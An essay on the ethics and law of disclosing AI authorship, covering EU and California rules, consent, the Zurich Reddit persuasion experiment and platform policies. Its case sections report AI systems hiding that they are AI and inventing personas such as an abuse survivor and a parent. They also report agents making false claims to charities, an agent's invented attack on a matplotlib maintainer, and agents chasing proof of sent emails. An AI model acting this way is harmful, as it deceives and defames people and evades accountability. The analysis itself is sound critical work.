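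The researchers tested whether six models would disclose in text that they were AI, using 20 ways of asking and 7,000 test cases for each model. They counted both evasive replies and claims to be human as failures. As ordinary assistants, most of the models disclosed almost every time, though EVI, a model from the voice-AI company Hume, did so much less often. Giving a model a simple human persona cut the rate to under 50% for most of them, and requiring it to stay in character cut it further. When the set-up called for a model to conceal that it was AI, every model disclosed in fewer than 1.5% of text cases. Adding a general reminder to disclose raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%.

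Two of the models also took spoken questions, in six synthetic voices. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text. Hume's model disclosed more often in speech under some conditions and less often under others. With only two models and such different results, it is hard to say whether people are more or less likely to get an honest answer on the phone than in text.

Gausen and colleagues tested only single exchanges in English, and the models they used are old as of December 2026. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem persists, though it measures something different. It tested whether models volunteer that they are AI when a user seems to be treating them as a person. Across 26 models, they failed to do so in 63% of checks. Grok-4.7, which broke the fewest of the researchers' rules overall, still failed 53.1% of these checks, and GPT-6-Astra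 failed 58.9%. The researchers kept only messages on which at least one of three older models had broken a rule, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary conversation.

Asking also protects only people who think to ask. A forum member who trusts the nurse is unlikely to suspect that the nurse is a bot, so she probably won't ask.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, which gives the current text, it includes three duties that matter here:

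- Providers, meaning those who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into use under their own name, must design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must put a machine-readable mark on generated text, images, audio and video. Standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the user's material are exempt.
- Deployers, meaning those who use a system professionally, must disclose deepfakes, and must also disclose AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

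The marking duty began on 2 December for systems already on the market in August, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a firm's worldwide turnover.

AI text on matters of public interest needs no label if it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that a spell-check isn't enough. The reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts, and the exemption no longer applies if an AI makes substantive changes afterwards. This seems a sensible place to draw the line, because readers can then hold someone responsible for the claims, which matters more than who wrote them.

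The rules are less strict for creative work. A deepfake in a film or other evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work must be disclosed, but this may be done in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The guidelines place AI-generated fantasy novels outside the disclosure duty for text altogether.

California's bot law, in force since 2019, is much narrower. It forbids using an automated account to deceive people about its artificial identity, but only to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot doesn't violate it. A person who pastes a model's text into her own account isn't using a bot as the law defines it.

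The two laws would probably apply to the seven cases as follows.

| Case | Article 50 | California's bot law |
|---|---|---|
| Dictated review | No duty on the owner, who is acting privately | Not covered, because a person posts it |
| Signed summary | Usually no visible label needed; claims about safety or health may need one | No breach, because the shop discloses |
| Invented buyer | Usually no visible label needed, but EU consumer law bans the review | Covered only if a bot posts it |
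| Labelled story | Label is voluntary | Not covered |
| Invented author | No label for the novel; a realistic AI portrait may need one | Not covered |
| Forum persona | Must reveal that it is an AI | Covered only if it aims at a sale or a vote |
| Unrequested message | Must reveal that it is an AI and whom it acts for | No breach, because it discloses |

The example of the invented buyer shows that a labelling rule may have little to do with honesty. Article 50 doesn't require the seller to add a visible label, because the guidelines exempt advertising and product descriptions from the text duty unless they make claims about matters such as health or consumer safety. A label wouldn't protect him either. The European Commission says that labelling has no bearing on whether content is illegal under other laws, and the EU's ban on fake reviews applies with or without a label.

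The Commission's definition of a deepfake covers a realistic image of a person who could plausibly exist, so a publisher who invents an author and generates a jacket portrait may have to label the portrait but not the AI-written novel. That makes some sense, since the portrait is presented as a picture of a real person and the novel isn't presented as fact. But the labelling duty wouldn't cover a made-up written biography of the author, and buyers would have to rely on general rules against misleading them.

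Under the guidelines, bots on social networks must say that they are bots, and say so again if somebody asks or seems confused. The duty falls on the provider, who may not be the person running the persona. The rates that Gausen and colleagues found under role-play suggest that the model often won't disclose if the provider relies on it alone to do so. In California, the same persona would be free to pose as a nurse in a general argument about night shifts, but the law would apply if the argument were meant to win votes for a ballot measure on hospital staffing.

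### When everyone knows it is an AI

The people in the policy chats knew they were talking to an AI, and it still changed their minds. Because the researchers assigned the notices at random, we can be fairly confident that revealing the bot's purpose made it less persuasive. But a 12-point shift doesn't show whether being persuaded harmed anyone. A bot could produce that shift with good evidence or with selective evidence, and Tarsney's account would treat the two cases differently.

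The evidence on flattery comes closer to showing harm. Ibrahim and colleagues gave everyone a flattering chatbot, so their experiment can't show what effect the flattery had. They cite earlier experiments that compared flattering chatbots with less flattering ones and found that flattery made people less willing to repair a conflict. Those experiments support a causal claim, but they measured what people said they intended to do after a short chat. Someone who says she won't apologise to her sister may still ring her the next morning. If she doesn't, her sister is worse off too, and a label on the chatbot couldn't have warned the sister.

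AI companions, which people use for friendship or romance, raise the same worry over months instead of minutes. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, models broke a rule against presenting themselves as a source of comfort or a replacement for other people in 63% of the relevant checks. But the researchers say a violation marks behaviour linked to risk, not a demonstrated harm to a user.

The most serious allegations come from lawsuits. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to a teenager's suicide after he went from using it for homework to confiding in it. These are allegations, not court findings. Even an accurate record of one person's conversations may not show what would have happened without them, and most accounts of harm depend on that comparison. If companion users turn out to be lonelier than other people, the companion may have made them lonelier,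 or they may have started using it because they were already lonely.

The European Commission says that one notice may not be enough for AI companions, and that periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where users may form attachments. Reminders could help someone who has begun to forget that she is talking to an AI. They probably won't do much for someone who already knows, since the banner in the flattery experiment stayed on the screen throughout the conversation and had no detectable effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the chatbot instead, for example by having it ask about the other person's side of a quarrel before agreeing with the user.

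## Consent, and contact that an AI starts

Someone who buys a novel or scrolls down to a kettle's reviews has chosen to read what is there and can stop at any time. An unrequested email takes some of the recipient's attention before she can decide to ignore it, even if it is labeled "AI", because the label arrives with the email. A forum member who posts a question has invited replies, though probably only from people.

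### What consent requires

Consent can make it acceptable to do something that would otherwise wrong someone. For example, a dentist who drills a patient's tooth would be assaulting her if she hadn't agreed to it. On the usual view, her agreement counts only if she can make the decision, nobody forces her, she understands what the dentist is going to do, and she shows somehow that she agrees. It also covers only the treatment she agreed to, so accepting a filling doesn't mean accepting an extraction.

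The forum persona seems to fail on understanding:

1. Consent covers what a person understands she is agreeing to.
2. A member whom the operator has deceived about who is replying doesn't understand that part of the exchange.
3. So she hasn't agreed to that exchange. She has agreed to a different one, with a nurse.

A false belief defeats consent only if it concerns something that matters to the person's decision. A patient who wrongly thinks her dentist is married has still agreed to the filling. Suppose Ana would have left the discussion if she had known the nurse was a bot, while Ben would happily have stayed. If deception defeats consent only when the truth would have changed someone's mind, the operator had Ben's consent but not Ana's. But he couldn't know which of them would have stayed, and he hid the truth so that neither could choose. It seems fairer to say that he can't rely on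 either's agreement, though Ana has the stronger complaint.

A bigger gap in the argument is that much ordinary contact needs no consent. A stranger at a bus stop can remark on the weather without asking permission. Ana's not agreeing to talk to a bot doesn't show that the operator wronged her, unless he did something that required her agreement. Showing her one comment about night shifts probably didn't require it. Her agreement does matter if she tells the "nurse" about her own breakdown because she thinks a nurse will understand, or if the operator is running an experiment on her.

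### Thin consent, and a site's terms

People online rarely give the kind of informed consent a dentist needs before treatment. They talk to strangers with made-up usernames even though they can't check anyone's job or age. One reader comment under Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) argues that the source of the words can't matter when everybody on Reddit is pseudonymous. Another claims that Reddit already consisted largely of bots.

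But people can carry on despite a risk without consenting to the harm. Someone who walks home through a park may know that a thief could take her phone, but she hasn't agreed to the theft. Pseudonyms are also a poor comparison. A name like "kettlefan82" openly withholds the writer's identity, whereas an AI that writes "I've been a nurse for ten years" supplies a false one.

Members' acceptance of a site's terms doesn't help the operator much either. The terms are an agreement with the company that runs the site, and few members read them. If page 30 mentioned bots, a court might hold members to it, but they still wouldn't know that the nurse could be a bot. A notice at the top of the forum saying "some accounts here are research bots" would come much closer to real consent, because members could see it and leave.

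### The University of Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models argue with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users. Members post an opinion they hold, ask others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the researchers used dozens of accounts. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments. None of the comments disclosed that they were written by an AI.

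Members found out in late April 2025 from CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), an announcement by the forum's moderators. The researchers had told the moderators the month before. The models had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In one comment, the supposed writer said that a 22-year-old woman had abused him when he was 15.

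The models also received personal details about the people they were answering. A separate model inferred each person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their posting history. The moderators add that the university's ethics commission had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the commission.

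The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it, to make sure it wasn't harmful. This makes the invented identities harder to excuse, because they saw the false life stories and approved them.

PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the comments were three to six times more persuasive than those of humans. It is hard to know what that figure measures. A comment by an invented abuse survivor may win a delta because its argument is good, or because the reader doesn't like to contradict a survivor. The moderators also pointed out that the researchers had used different models for different parts of the work. And someone who awards a delta may think differently a month later.

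The university investigated and gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It said it had no legal power to stop publication, and that doing so would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. Its ethics commission promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before such experiments. Reddit called the study "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025). It was also issuing "formal legal demands" against the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The university later said the researchers had decided not to publish.

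### The researchers' defence

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed. In *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024), Doshi, Novacic and colleagues took another approach, putting five bots on a private server with invited participants to discuss a made-up ballot measure. The bots made false claims about the measure, and the students in the first trials failed to identify them as bots.

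The researchers were probably right that a secret field experiment could teach them something neither alternative could. Old posts don't show how the people who wrote them would respond to a new message, and people in a demonstration may behave differently from people at home. That explains why the researchers wanted to skip consent, but it doesn't show that they were entitled to. Disclosure also might not have ruined the study, since in later experiments labelled AI messages about policy persuaded people about as well as unlabelled ones, though labels might well have ruined the effect of the invented life stories.

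A reader of Retraction Watch suggests a compromise, borrowed from the ethicist Sissela Bok. A government can ask citizens whether they accept secret war plans in general, even though it can't ask them to approve each one. The researchers could have asked members whether they would accept some deceptive posts for research, without saying which. The moderators say they would have refused. If so, the researchers had good reason to expect that the members didn't consent, but that was a poor reason not to ask them.

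They also described the forum as an ethical setting, because people there ask for arguments against their own views. Someone who posts "change my view" can't complain that a reply tried to change it, but she hasn't invited anyone to profile her ethnicity and politics or to reply as a survivor who doesn't exist. The experiment could have tested whether AI argues well without profiling people or inventing a survivor.

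Finally, the researchers said that the bot "did little harm". Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed and cited the distress in the forum's discussion. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University thought the study had damaged the forum, because members might no longer trust that they were talking to people. Nobody seems to have measured either effect, so the harm may have been small. Even so, members can object that they didn't consent, just as a homeowner can object to a neighbour who lets himself in and reads on the sofa without damaging anything.

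### A chatbot with a child

In 2024 Facebook was testing a bot that answered questions in groups when nobody had replied within an hour. In one education group, the bot posted as Meta AI and told parents it had a child who was both gifted and disabled ("2e", or twice exceptional) and was in New York's programme for gifted pupils. Willison (2024) called this inexcusable.

The bot's name was on the reply, so few parents can have believed that Meta AI had a child. The falsehood still mattered, because a parent who asks about a school programme wants to hear from someone whose child has attended it, and the bot claimed that experience without having it. Readers might also have wondered whether the rest of the advice was made up.

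This was less intrusive than an email, since the parent had asked a question. But she had asked other parents, and Facebook chose to have a machine answer after an hour without replies. Waiting an hour is some defence, because she might otherwise have got no answer. The AI could have given her that benefit honestly by linking to the programme's admissions page and not claiming to have a family.

### The thank-you email to Rob Pike

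On Christmas Day 2025, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, to thank him for decades of work. The email included a notice that he was dealing with an AI system. Pike responded with a furious public post that criticized the AI industry as much as the message.

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the project's logs to reconstruct how an AI agent came to email Pike. A non-profit called Sage runs AI Village, where agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue goals that Sage's staff set. That week's goal was to do random acts of kindness. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change, which reveals the author's email. It typed and sent the message, then checked that the number of sent emails had gone from 58 to 59. No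 person chose Pike or read the email before the agent sent it.

The staff had told the agents that an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a model-written summary that may contain errors, the agents sent hundreds of emails and put their effort into proving they had sent them. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, answered "Stop." The summary mentions one warm reply, from someone with a chair-caning business.

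The objection in Pike's case didn't depend on a false claim about the sender, and the email can't have taken him more than a minute to read. In a Hacker News discussion, benatkin mocked the idea that a thank-you note could require consent, and said that relatives had sent emptier Christmas emails. Another commenter answered that nobody had decided to thank Pike, so it wasn't a thank-you note. That seems right, since thanks, like an apology, have to come from somebody. The email was therefore just an unwanted message, which is a small intrusion when it happens once.

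Willison objects that a human should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, answered for the message. He thought the time wasted was "pretty minimal", but had the agents stop sending unsolicited email. The sender's name led some people to blame Anthropic, which had no part in the project.

In the 1980s, Pike himself designed a program that posted to an online singles group under a human-sounding name and fooled many readers, according to Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026). Unlike the email to Pike, the program concealed what it was, but the group's readers had gone there to read posts by strangers.

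Agents in an earlier AI Village project were less truthful. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that over two weeks they tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of which contained false statements. The charity Heifer International turned down the agents' tool for checking eligibility for benefits, but the agents later told other charities that Heifer had validated it. Only a few dozen emails reached anybody, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses.

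### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain it, closed the request. The project requires a human to be involved in new code, and this task was meant for beginners who wanted to learn. The agent responded with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) describes.

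In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent's post was about 1,100 words long and contained invented facts. He adds that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link to its blog without reading his account. Those comments aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that the post damaged his reputation.

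The agent's post wronged Shambaugh because it made false and damaging claims about him and left him with nobody to hold to account. He spent hours that day writing a reply, and for about a week he didn't know who was running the agent. His lack of consent explains little of what was wrong, because critics don't need permission from the people they criticise, and an honest bad review would be worth less if they did.

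The operator then came forward anonymously. They said they had set the agent up to fix bugs in scientific software, hadn't told it to attack anyone and hadn't read the post. When it reported comments from other people, they usually told it to respond by itself. Its instructions included "Don't stand down", but nothing openly malicious. The operator didn't explain why they left it running for six days after the attack.

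Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the post, and 5% that there was no agent. Activity records support the first possibility. Shambaugh found that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. But a person could have sent one instruction and left the agent running, so the records don't prove that it acted without direction.

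A commenter on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) holds the human responsible either way, because an AI, like a typewriter, can't take responsibility. A dog may be a better comparison, since a typewriter doesn't choose its words. An owner who lets a dog loose is responsible if it bites someone, even if he didn't tell it to. But this principle is little help in practice to someone who can't find the AI's owner.

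The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI had made up. This also spread a falsehood about him to a large audience, but the site admitted it and withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh had no such remedy against the agent's operator, who stayed anonymous and offered what Shambaugh called a half-hearted apology.

### Messages since then

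Some recipients don't mind being contacted by an AI. In late February 2026 an agent emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, about his recent paper on consciousness in AI models. It said in the second paragraph that it was a language model. Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* reports that Shevlin found the email sophisticated and wrote back. The agent couldn't read his reply, possibly because of an error. Its creator, a Stanford student, identified himself nearly a month later. Shevlin seems to have been more intrigued than annoyed, but anyone who starts a correspondence should be able to receive replies.

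Other agents have taken up people's working hours. Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to reverse its own mistakes. It also applied to the police for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the sketch back for revision. Willison (2026) considers this worse than the email to Pike, since the suppliers and police had not opted in and couldn't just press delete. Agents can also pose greater dangers than lost time. In August 2026, Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) reported an incident disclosed by the UK's AI Security Institute.

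The best-documented flood of emails from AI agents came from iLands, a platform where people set up agents to earn money. Its agents wrote to journalists, lawyers and academics offering services such as fact-checking an article for $20 or describing what street-view maps show. Jeff Sebo, who works on the ethics of AI at New York University, said he had received about 40 emails in a week (Koebler, 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*). Most asked for money in some form. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes half a dozen that its writer received in two days.

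Many of these emails identified their senders as agents, so deception wasn't the main complaint. The founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and said that neither a person nor an instruction from the platform was behind the messages, but that "the burden on recipients is just as real". iLands added an unsubscribe link, which was an improvement, but until then recipients had no simple way to refuse the emails.

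Agents that declare themselves can be refused too. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, prints an email from an agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It complained that websites block bots that identify themselves just as they block bots that hide, which encourages hiding. This is a real problem with incentives, but nobody has to let a bot in because it identifies itself. A second agent told Schneier that it had read the sign-up questions of hundreds of online communities and found eight containing traps for bots, and that it hadn't applied to any of them. Such a trap is a fairly clear way for a community to refuse consent in advance, and an agent can respect it without anyone having to complain.

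### Is it different from a human cold email?

People often send strangers unsolicited emails, and a good one can lead to a job or a friendship. A researcher who publishes a work email address presumably accepts getting some. If a student may write to Sebo about his papers, it isn't obvious why an AI agent may not.

One difference is the effort it takes to send a message. Suppose a decent cold email takes ten minutes to write and one minute to read. Someone who writes them for eight hours can send 48, which take up 48 minutes of other people's time. An agent can send 1,000 while its operator sleeps, and those take up nearly 17 hours. Sebo can also infer from the student's ten minutes of work that she cared enough to choose him, but he can infer almost nothing of the kind from an agent's flattering reference to his research, because it could have written a similar one to every philosopher in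 the country.

A human spammer with a mailing list has the same advantages, so these differences don't depend on the sender being an AI. They also disappear if a student has a model draft one email, reads it, decides to send it to Sebo and waits for his answer. That is an ordinary cold email with help on the wording, even if her agent found his paper for her. With the iLands emails, no person had decided that the message was worth this particular recipient's time.

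AI senders also differ from human ones in how they handle replies. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes an iLands email that offered to write a marketing memo, disclosed that it came from an AI, and ended with "no is a complete answer". Kgomo still didn't know who would take responsibility for the exchange if he replied. A person can be expected to remember a "no", but an agent may lose it when its session ends, and the next agent on the same platform may never have seen it. Tang said that iLands was still working on ways to stop different agents from writing to the same person, so at that point a recipient who refused one agent could expect to hear from another.

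## Platform rules and why breaking them can be wrong

Most websites that want to limit AI text publish a rule and rely mainly on people to follow it, rather than setting traps for bots. But a site's owners can't make something wrong just by forbidding it. Suppose the woman who dictated her kettle review posts it on a site that bans all AI-written text, and everything in the review is true. If she has still done something wrong, it is probably because she agreed to the rule, because other members accept the inconvenience of following it, or because readers rely on it.

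### She agreed to the rule

She accepted the site's terms when she opened her account, so she may have broken a promise. Few people read such terms, but that doesn't excuse someone who knew about the ban and could easily have posted her review elsewhere.

A more serious problem is that she made the promise to the company that runs the site, so the promise can't explain what she owes readers. If the company privately allowed her to ignore the ban, she would no longer be breaking a promise, but readers who trusted the ban could still complain.

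Agreement to a platform's rules also counts for less when people have no good alternative. arXiv is a free server where researchers post papers before peer review. According to CERN Courier (2026), it has long been the main place to do this in physics and several other fields. A physicist who dislikes arXiv's rules therefore can't leave as easily as someone who posts product reviews on a shopping site.

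Nobody can agree to a rule that a site hasn't published. The maintainers of the Rust programming language adopted a policy on AI-written contributions in August 2026. Rust Blog's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) says that until then they had enforced their rules inconsistently and hadn't published them anywhere. A contributor whose AI-written code they rejected before August may have annoyed them, but she hadn't broken any agreement with them.

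### Other people keep the rule

In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that when people restrict their own freedom by following a shared rule, those who benefit owe it to them to follow it too. On a review site that bans AI-written reviews, members may spend half an hour writing each review by hand. If another member reads their reviews but has a model write her review of a kettle, she seems to be taking advantage of them.

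The essayist Gwern makes a similar point in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, a proposal for LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Readers spend time on a comment because they trust that its author tried to make it worth reading. Gwern thinks writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it, and that people who paste in a chatbot's unimproved answer pollute a commons, since any reader could have asked the chatbot.

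The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Hart's principle with the example of a man whose neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it. The man may enjoy listening from his window, but he doesn't owe them a day of his time when they decide it's his turn. This objection is weaker in the case of the kettle's owner, because she chose to join the site. A better objection is that her shortcut may not harm the other members. If she has checked her review and it is as useful as theirs, it's hard to see what they have lost, even if she did less work.

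Fairness is a much better reason to follow rules that protect something scarce, such as moderators' time. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect from authors who use AI and improves its volunteer moderation. A researcher who submits a third paper in a month through a colleague's account takes up moderators' time that other researchers have agreed not to use.

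Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the number of papers depend on how many the volunteers can handle rather than on how much science people are doing. Even rejected papers count towards it. This holds back productive laboratories and is a good argument for finding another way to moderate, but it doesn't justify one researcher ignoring the cap while others wait until next month.

### Readers rely on the rule

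A published rule also affects what readers can assume. If a site bans AI-written reviews and enforces the ban, readers may reasonably conclude that a person wrote every review. Someone who knows this and posts an AI-written review without saying so misleads them.

A poster who breaks a site's rule misleads only the readers who know the rule and trust people to follow it. Many readers have never seen the rule, and others assume that people break it, so neither group falsely believes that the post follows it. The false belief also has to matter to the reader, which it wouldn't if the rule only set the time of day when members must write their reviews.

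Readers can also have expectations that no rule spells out. The Irish Times column *'We must delete the humans,' the AI bot told his internet pals* describes a businessman whose AI agent arranges his meetings under a human name. He told the columnist that nobody seemed to suspect it was an AI. No site had banned this, but the people who emailed him presumably thought they were dealing with a human assistant, because most assistants are human. Written rules are more useful where customs haven't settled, for example on how much a model may edit somebody's essay.

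Two sites can have different disclosure rules, which can make the same text honest on one and deceptive on the other. Suppose a man writes an essay and has a model rewrite most of its sentences. Amazon's *Content Guidelines* for Kindle self-publishing class the essay as "AI-assisted", because he created it and used AI to refine it, so he needn't tell Amazon. On LessWrong, text that a model has substantially revised must go in a block labelled with the model's name. If he posts the essay there without a block, members who know the policy will think he chose the sentences himself, whereas buyers of the Kindle book have no such rule to rely on.

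### What different rules restrict

Rules about AI text may govern who chooses the words, how much work a person puts in, or how much each person can post. The table shows how six such rules apply to the dictated review and the labelled story, assuming each site would otherwise publish both.

| What the rule concerns | Dictated review | Labelled story |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship (LibraryThing) | Banned if it counts as "AI-created", even with a label | Members can list the book, but can't post the text except for discussion |
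| A person's own words (LessWrong) | No label if the model only edited lightly | Must go in a labelled block; moderators would probably reject it from a new user |
| Human improvement (Gwern's proposal) | Allowed if she checks and improves the draft | Allowed unedited, as a sample of AI writing |
| Disclosure (Kindle) | No notice if she created the text and AI refined it | The publisher must tell Amazon |
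| First-hand experience (Yelp, Google) | Allowed, because she used the kettle | Not relevant, because it isn't a review |
| Volume (arXiv) | Counts as one item | Counts as one item |

LibraryThing, where members catalogue and review books, has the strictest of these rules. It bans AI-created text in reviews and summaries "even if labelled". The site's founder announced the ban when ChatGPT was new. Writing as timspalding in *Terms of Service*, he said AI reviews weren't yet a major threat, but showed how easily he could get them. He asked for one review of *The Hunger Games* that mixed up the characters' names, and another that promoted a romance novel by the supposed reviewer.

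A ban like this spares moderators from judging whether each AI review is any good, but it also covers reviews that members dictated. An older LibraryThing policy seems to address the real concern more directly. It let publishers give away books in return for reviews but not insist on favourable ones, because the site wanted readers to be confident that reviews weren't manipulation or spam. An honest dictated review wouldn't undermine that confidence.

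LessWrong used to ask people who wrote with AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. It also told them to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, which in practice banned most AI text. In March 2026 its moderators replaced these rules with the labelled blocks, as they explain in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. They want posts to be testimony, so an author who is asked why he is so confident of a claim shouldn't have to reply that a model wrote the sentence and he isn't confident of it.

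The moderators' replies to questions give the kettle's owner fairly clear guidance. One researcher dictates his drafts, has Google's Gemini write them up in his style, and then edits the result. A moderator told him that he needn't label a transcript if the editing afterwards is light, which allows changing a few separate sentences but not rewriting several in a row. The researcher suggested that authors could instead declare that they stood by a post as if they had written it. The moderator replied that people, including some of the forum's most respected members, are surprisingly bad at judging whether they do.

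LessWrong lets an AI agent contribute only with a human who puts substantial thought into the post and vouches for it. The one exception is that an agent may post alone if it has little-known information and believes, after careful thought, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects, even if somebody wants it kept secret. This exception could reveal important information, but readers would find it especially hard to check a startling secret that no person had vouched for.

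Amazon requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text to Amazon, not to buyers. A publisher could therefore follow this rule and still let readers believe an invented author is real, though the made-up biography might break a separate Amazon rule against descriptions meant to mislead customers. Amazon also counts text as AI-generated if a model created it, even if a person then edits it heavily, so Avasthi's article would probably count. According to a note at the top, Avasthi "ranted to Claude", had it organise the complaints into a post, and revised the draft wherever they disagreed. This note gives readers more information about where the ideas came from than the label "AI-generated" would.

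The labelled story may be acceptable to one company and not to another. Many bookshops and libraries buy their stock through the distributor Ingram. In *Publishing's Thoughts on AI*, whitneyafoster writes that the guidelines for IngramSpark, Ingram's self-publishing service, prohibit content "created using automated means". A publisher that follows this rule and sells only through Kindle hasn't deceived anyone. A distributor can refuse a book for commercial reasons, much as a shop can decide not to stock thrillers.

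For product reviews, a rule requiring first-hand experience seems best. It allows a real customer's dictated review and excludes a review from an invented buyer, whether a person or a model wrote the words. Its main drawback is that it may also exclude accurate reviews by anyone or anything that isn't a customer, such as an AI agent that tested some accounting software. A site could put those reviews in a separate section.

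A cap on volume would stop one account from posting a hundred versions of a review, but it wouldn't stop a single fake one. How strict a cap should be depends on what it protects. Publishers Weekly reported that Amazon limited Kindle publishers to three new titles a day in 2023. That still allows more than a thousand books a year, while arXiv's cap allows 24 papers, presumably because volunteers have to look at them.

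### Rules that nobody can enforce

When LibraryThing announced its ban, one member asked how the site would tell which reviews came from an AI. arXiv has avoided part of this problem by punishing only what it can prove. Under a policy it clarified in 2026, authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains what its scientific director calls "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist or a model's note to fill in the real numbers. An author who deletes the note before submitting may avoid suspension. Even this policy may be hard to apply at scale, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026).

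A rule that nobody can enforce can still bind the people who promised to follow it, just as someone who promises to keep a secret is bound by it even if nobody could ever find out that she told. But the other two reasons for keeping a rule, fairness to other members and honesty toward readers, do get weaker. If most members of a review site ignore its ban on AI-written reviews, a member who also ignores it isn't taking advantage of many people, and if everyone knows this, she misleads very few readers. Keeping an unenforced ban may even do some harm, because newcomers who read it will trust the reviews more than they should.

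### People who need the help

A ban on AI text barely affects a fluent writer who can type easily, but it may be much harder on someone who is dyslexic, can't type, or is writing in a third language. This weakens the argument from fairness, since people have less reason to follow a shared rule when most of the burden falls on them. LibraryThing's rule applies even to labeled AI text, so these members can't comply by disclosing that they used AI.

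Some bans have exceptions for particular tools. Crimespree Magazine, which covers crime fiction, refuses to review books made with generative AI but accepts spelling checkers, grammar checkers and screen reading. It also refuses books that used AI for translation, which leaves out some of the writers who most need help. But LessWrong lets people write in their own language and have a model translate the text directly, without improving it.

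Language requirements can add to the burden. When arXiv announced that every submission would need an English version, it drew more than 45 opposing comments within weeks, according to Physics Today. Its administrators reasonably argued that moderators can't judge papers in languages they can't read. But a site that requires English and forbids AI help with it would effectively force many people to hire a translator.

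LessWrong's moderators warn that a model's edits often change what a sentence means, and that authors miss the changes. Writers with limited English are more likely to miss them. A site could ask these writers to post the original below the translation, so that other readers could catch mistakes. That seems better than a ban, and it would take only a few seconds.

### Sites that post their own AI text

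Some companies that restrict their users' AI text offer AI tools themselves. Amazon requires publishers to report AI translations but offers its own translation and artificial-voice services. LibraryThing has tested an AI search that suggests books from descriptions such as "novel about Jesuits in space". The developer who introduced it called himself an AI sceptic but thought this was a wholesome use.

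LibraryThing's ban on AI reviews is consistent with its use of AI in search. The ban protects readers who want the opinion of somebody who has read the book, and a search result doesn't imply that anyone has. A shop would be harder to defend if it banned AI reviews as unreliable but put an unchecked AI summary above the human ones. Summaries can go badly wrong. At the start of 2025, the reading app Fable apologised after giving a user a racist summary of her reading. According to Smart Bitches, Trashy Books' *Fable's Reader Summary Features Racism (And Probably AI)* (2025), an AI probably wrote it.

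A user could fairly complain that such a shop expects her to accept a burden that it won't accept itself. This weakens her obligation to the shop, but it doesn't permit her to mislead other shoppers, who had no part in the decision.

### Moltbook, where people pose as bots

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a forum where AI agents post and people only watch. Within days, agents appeared to have discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and called for the end of humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

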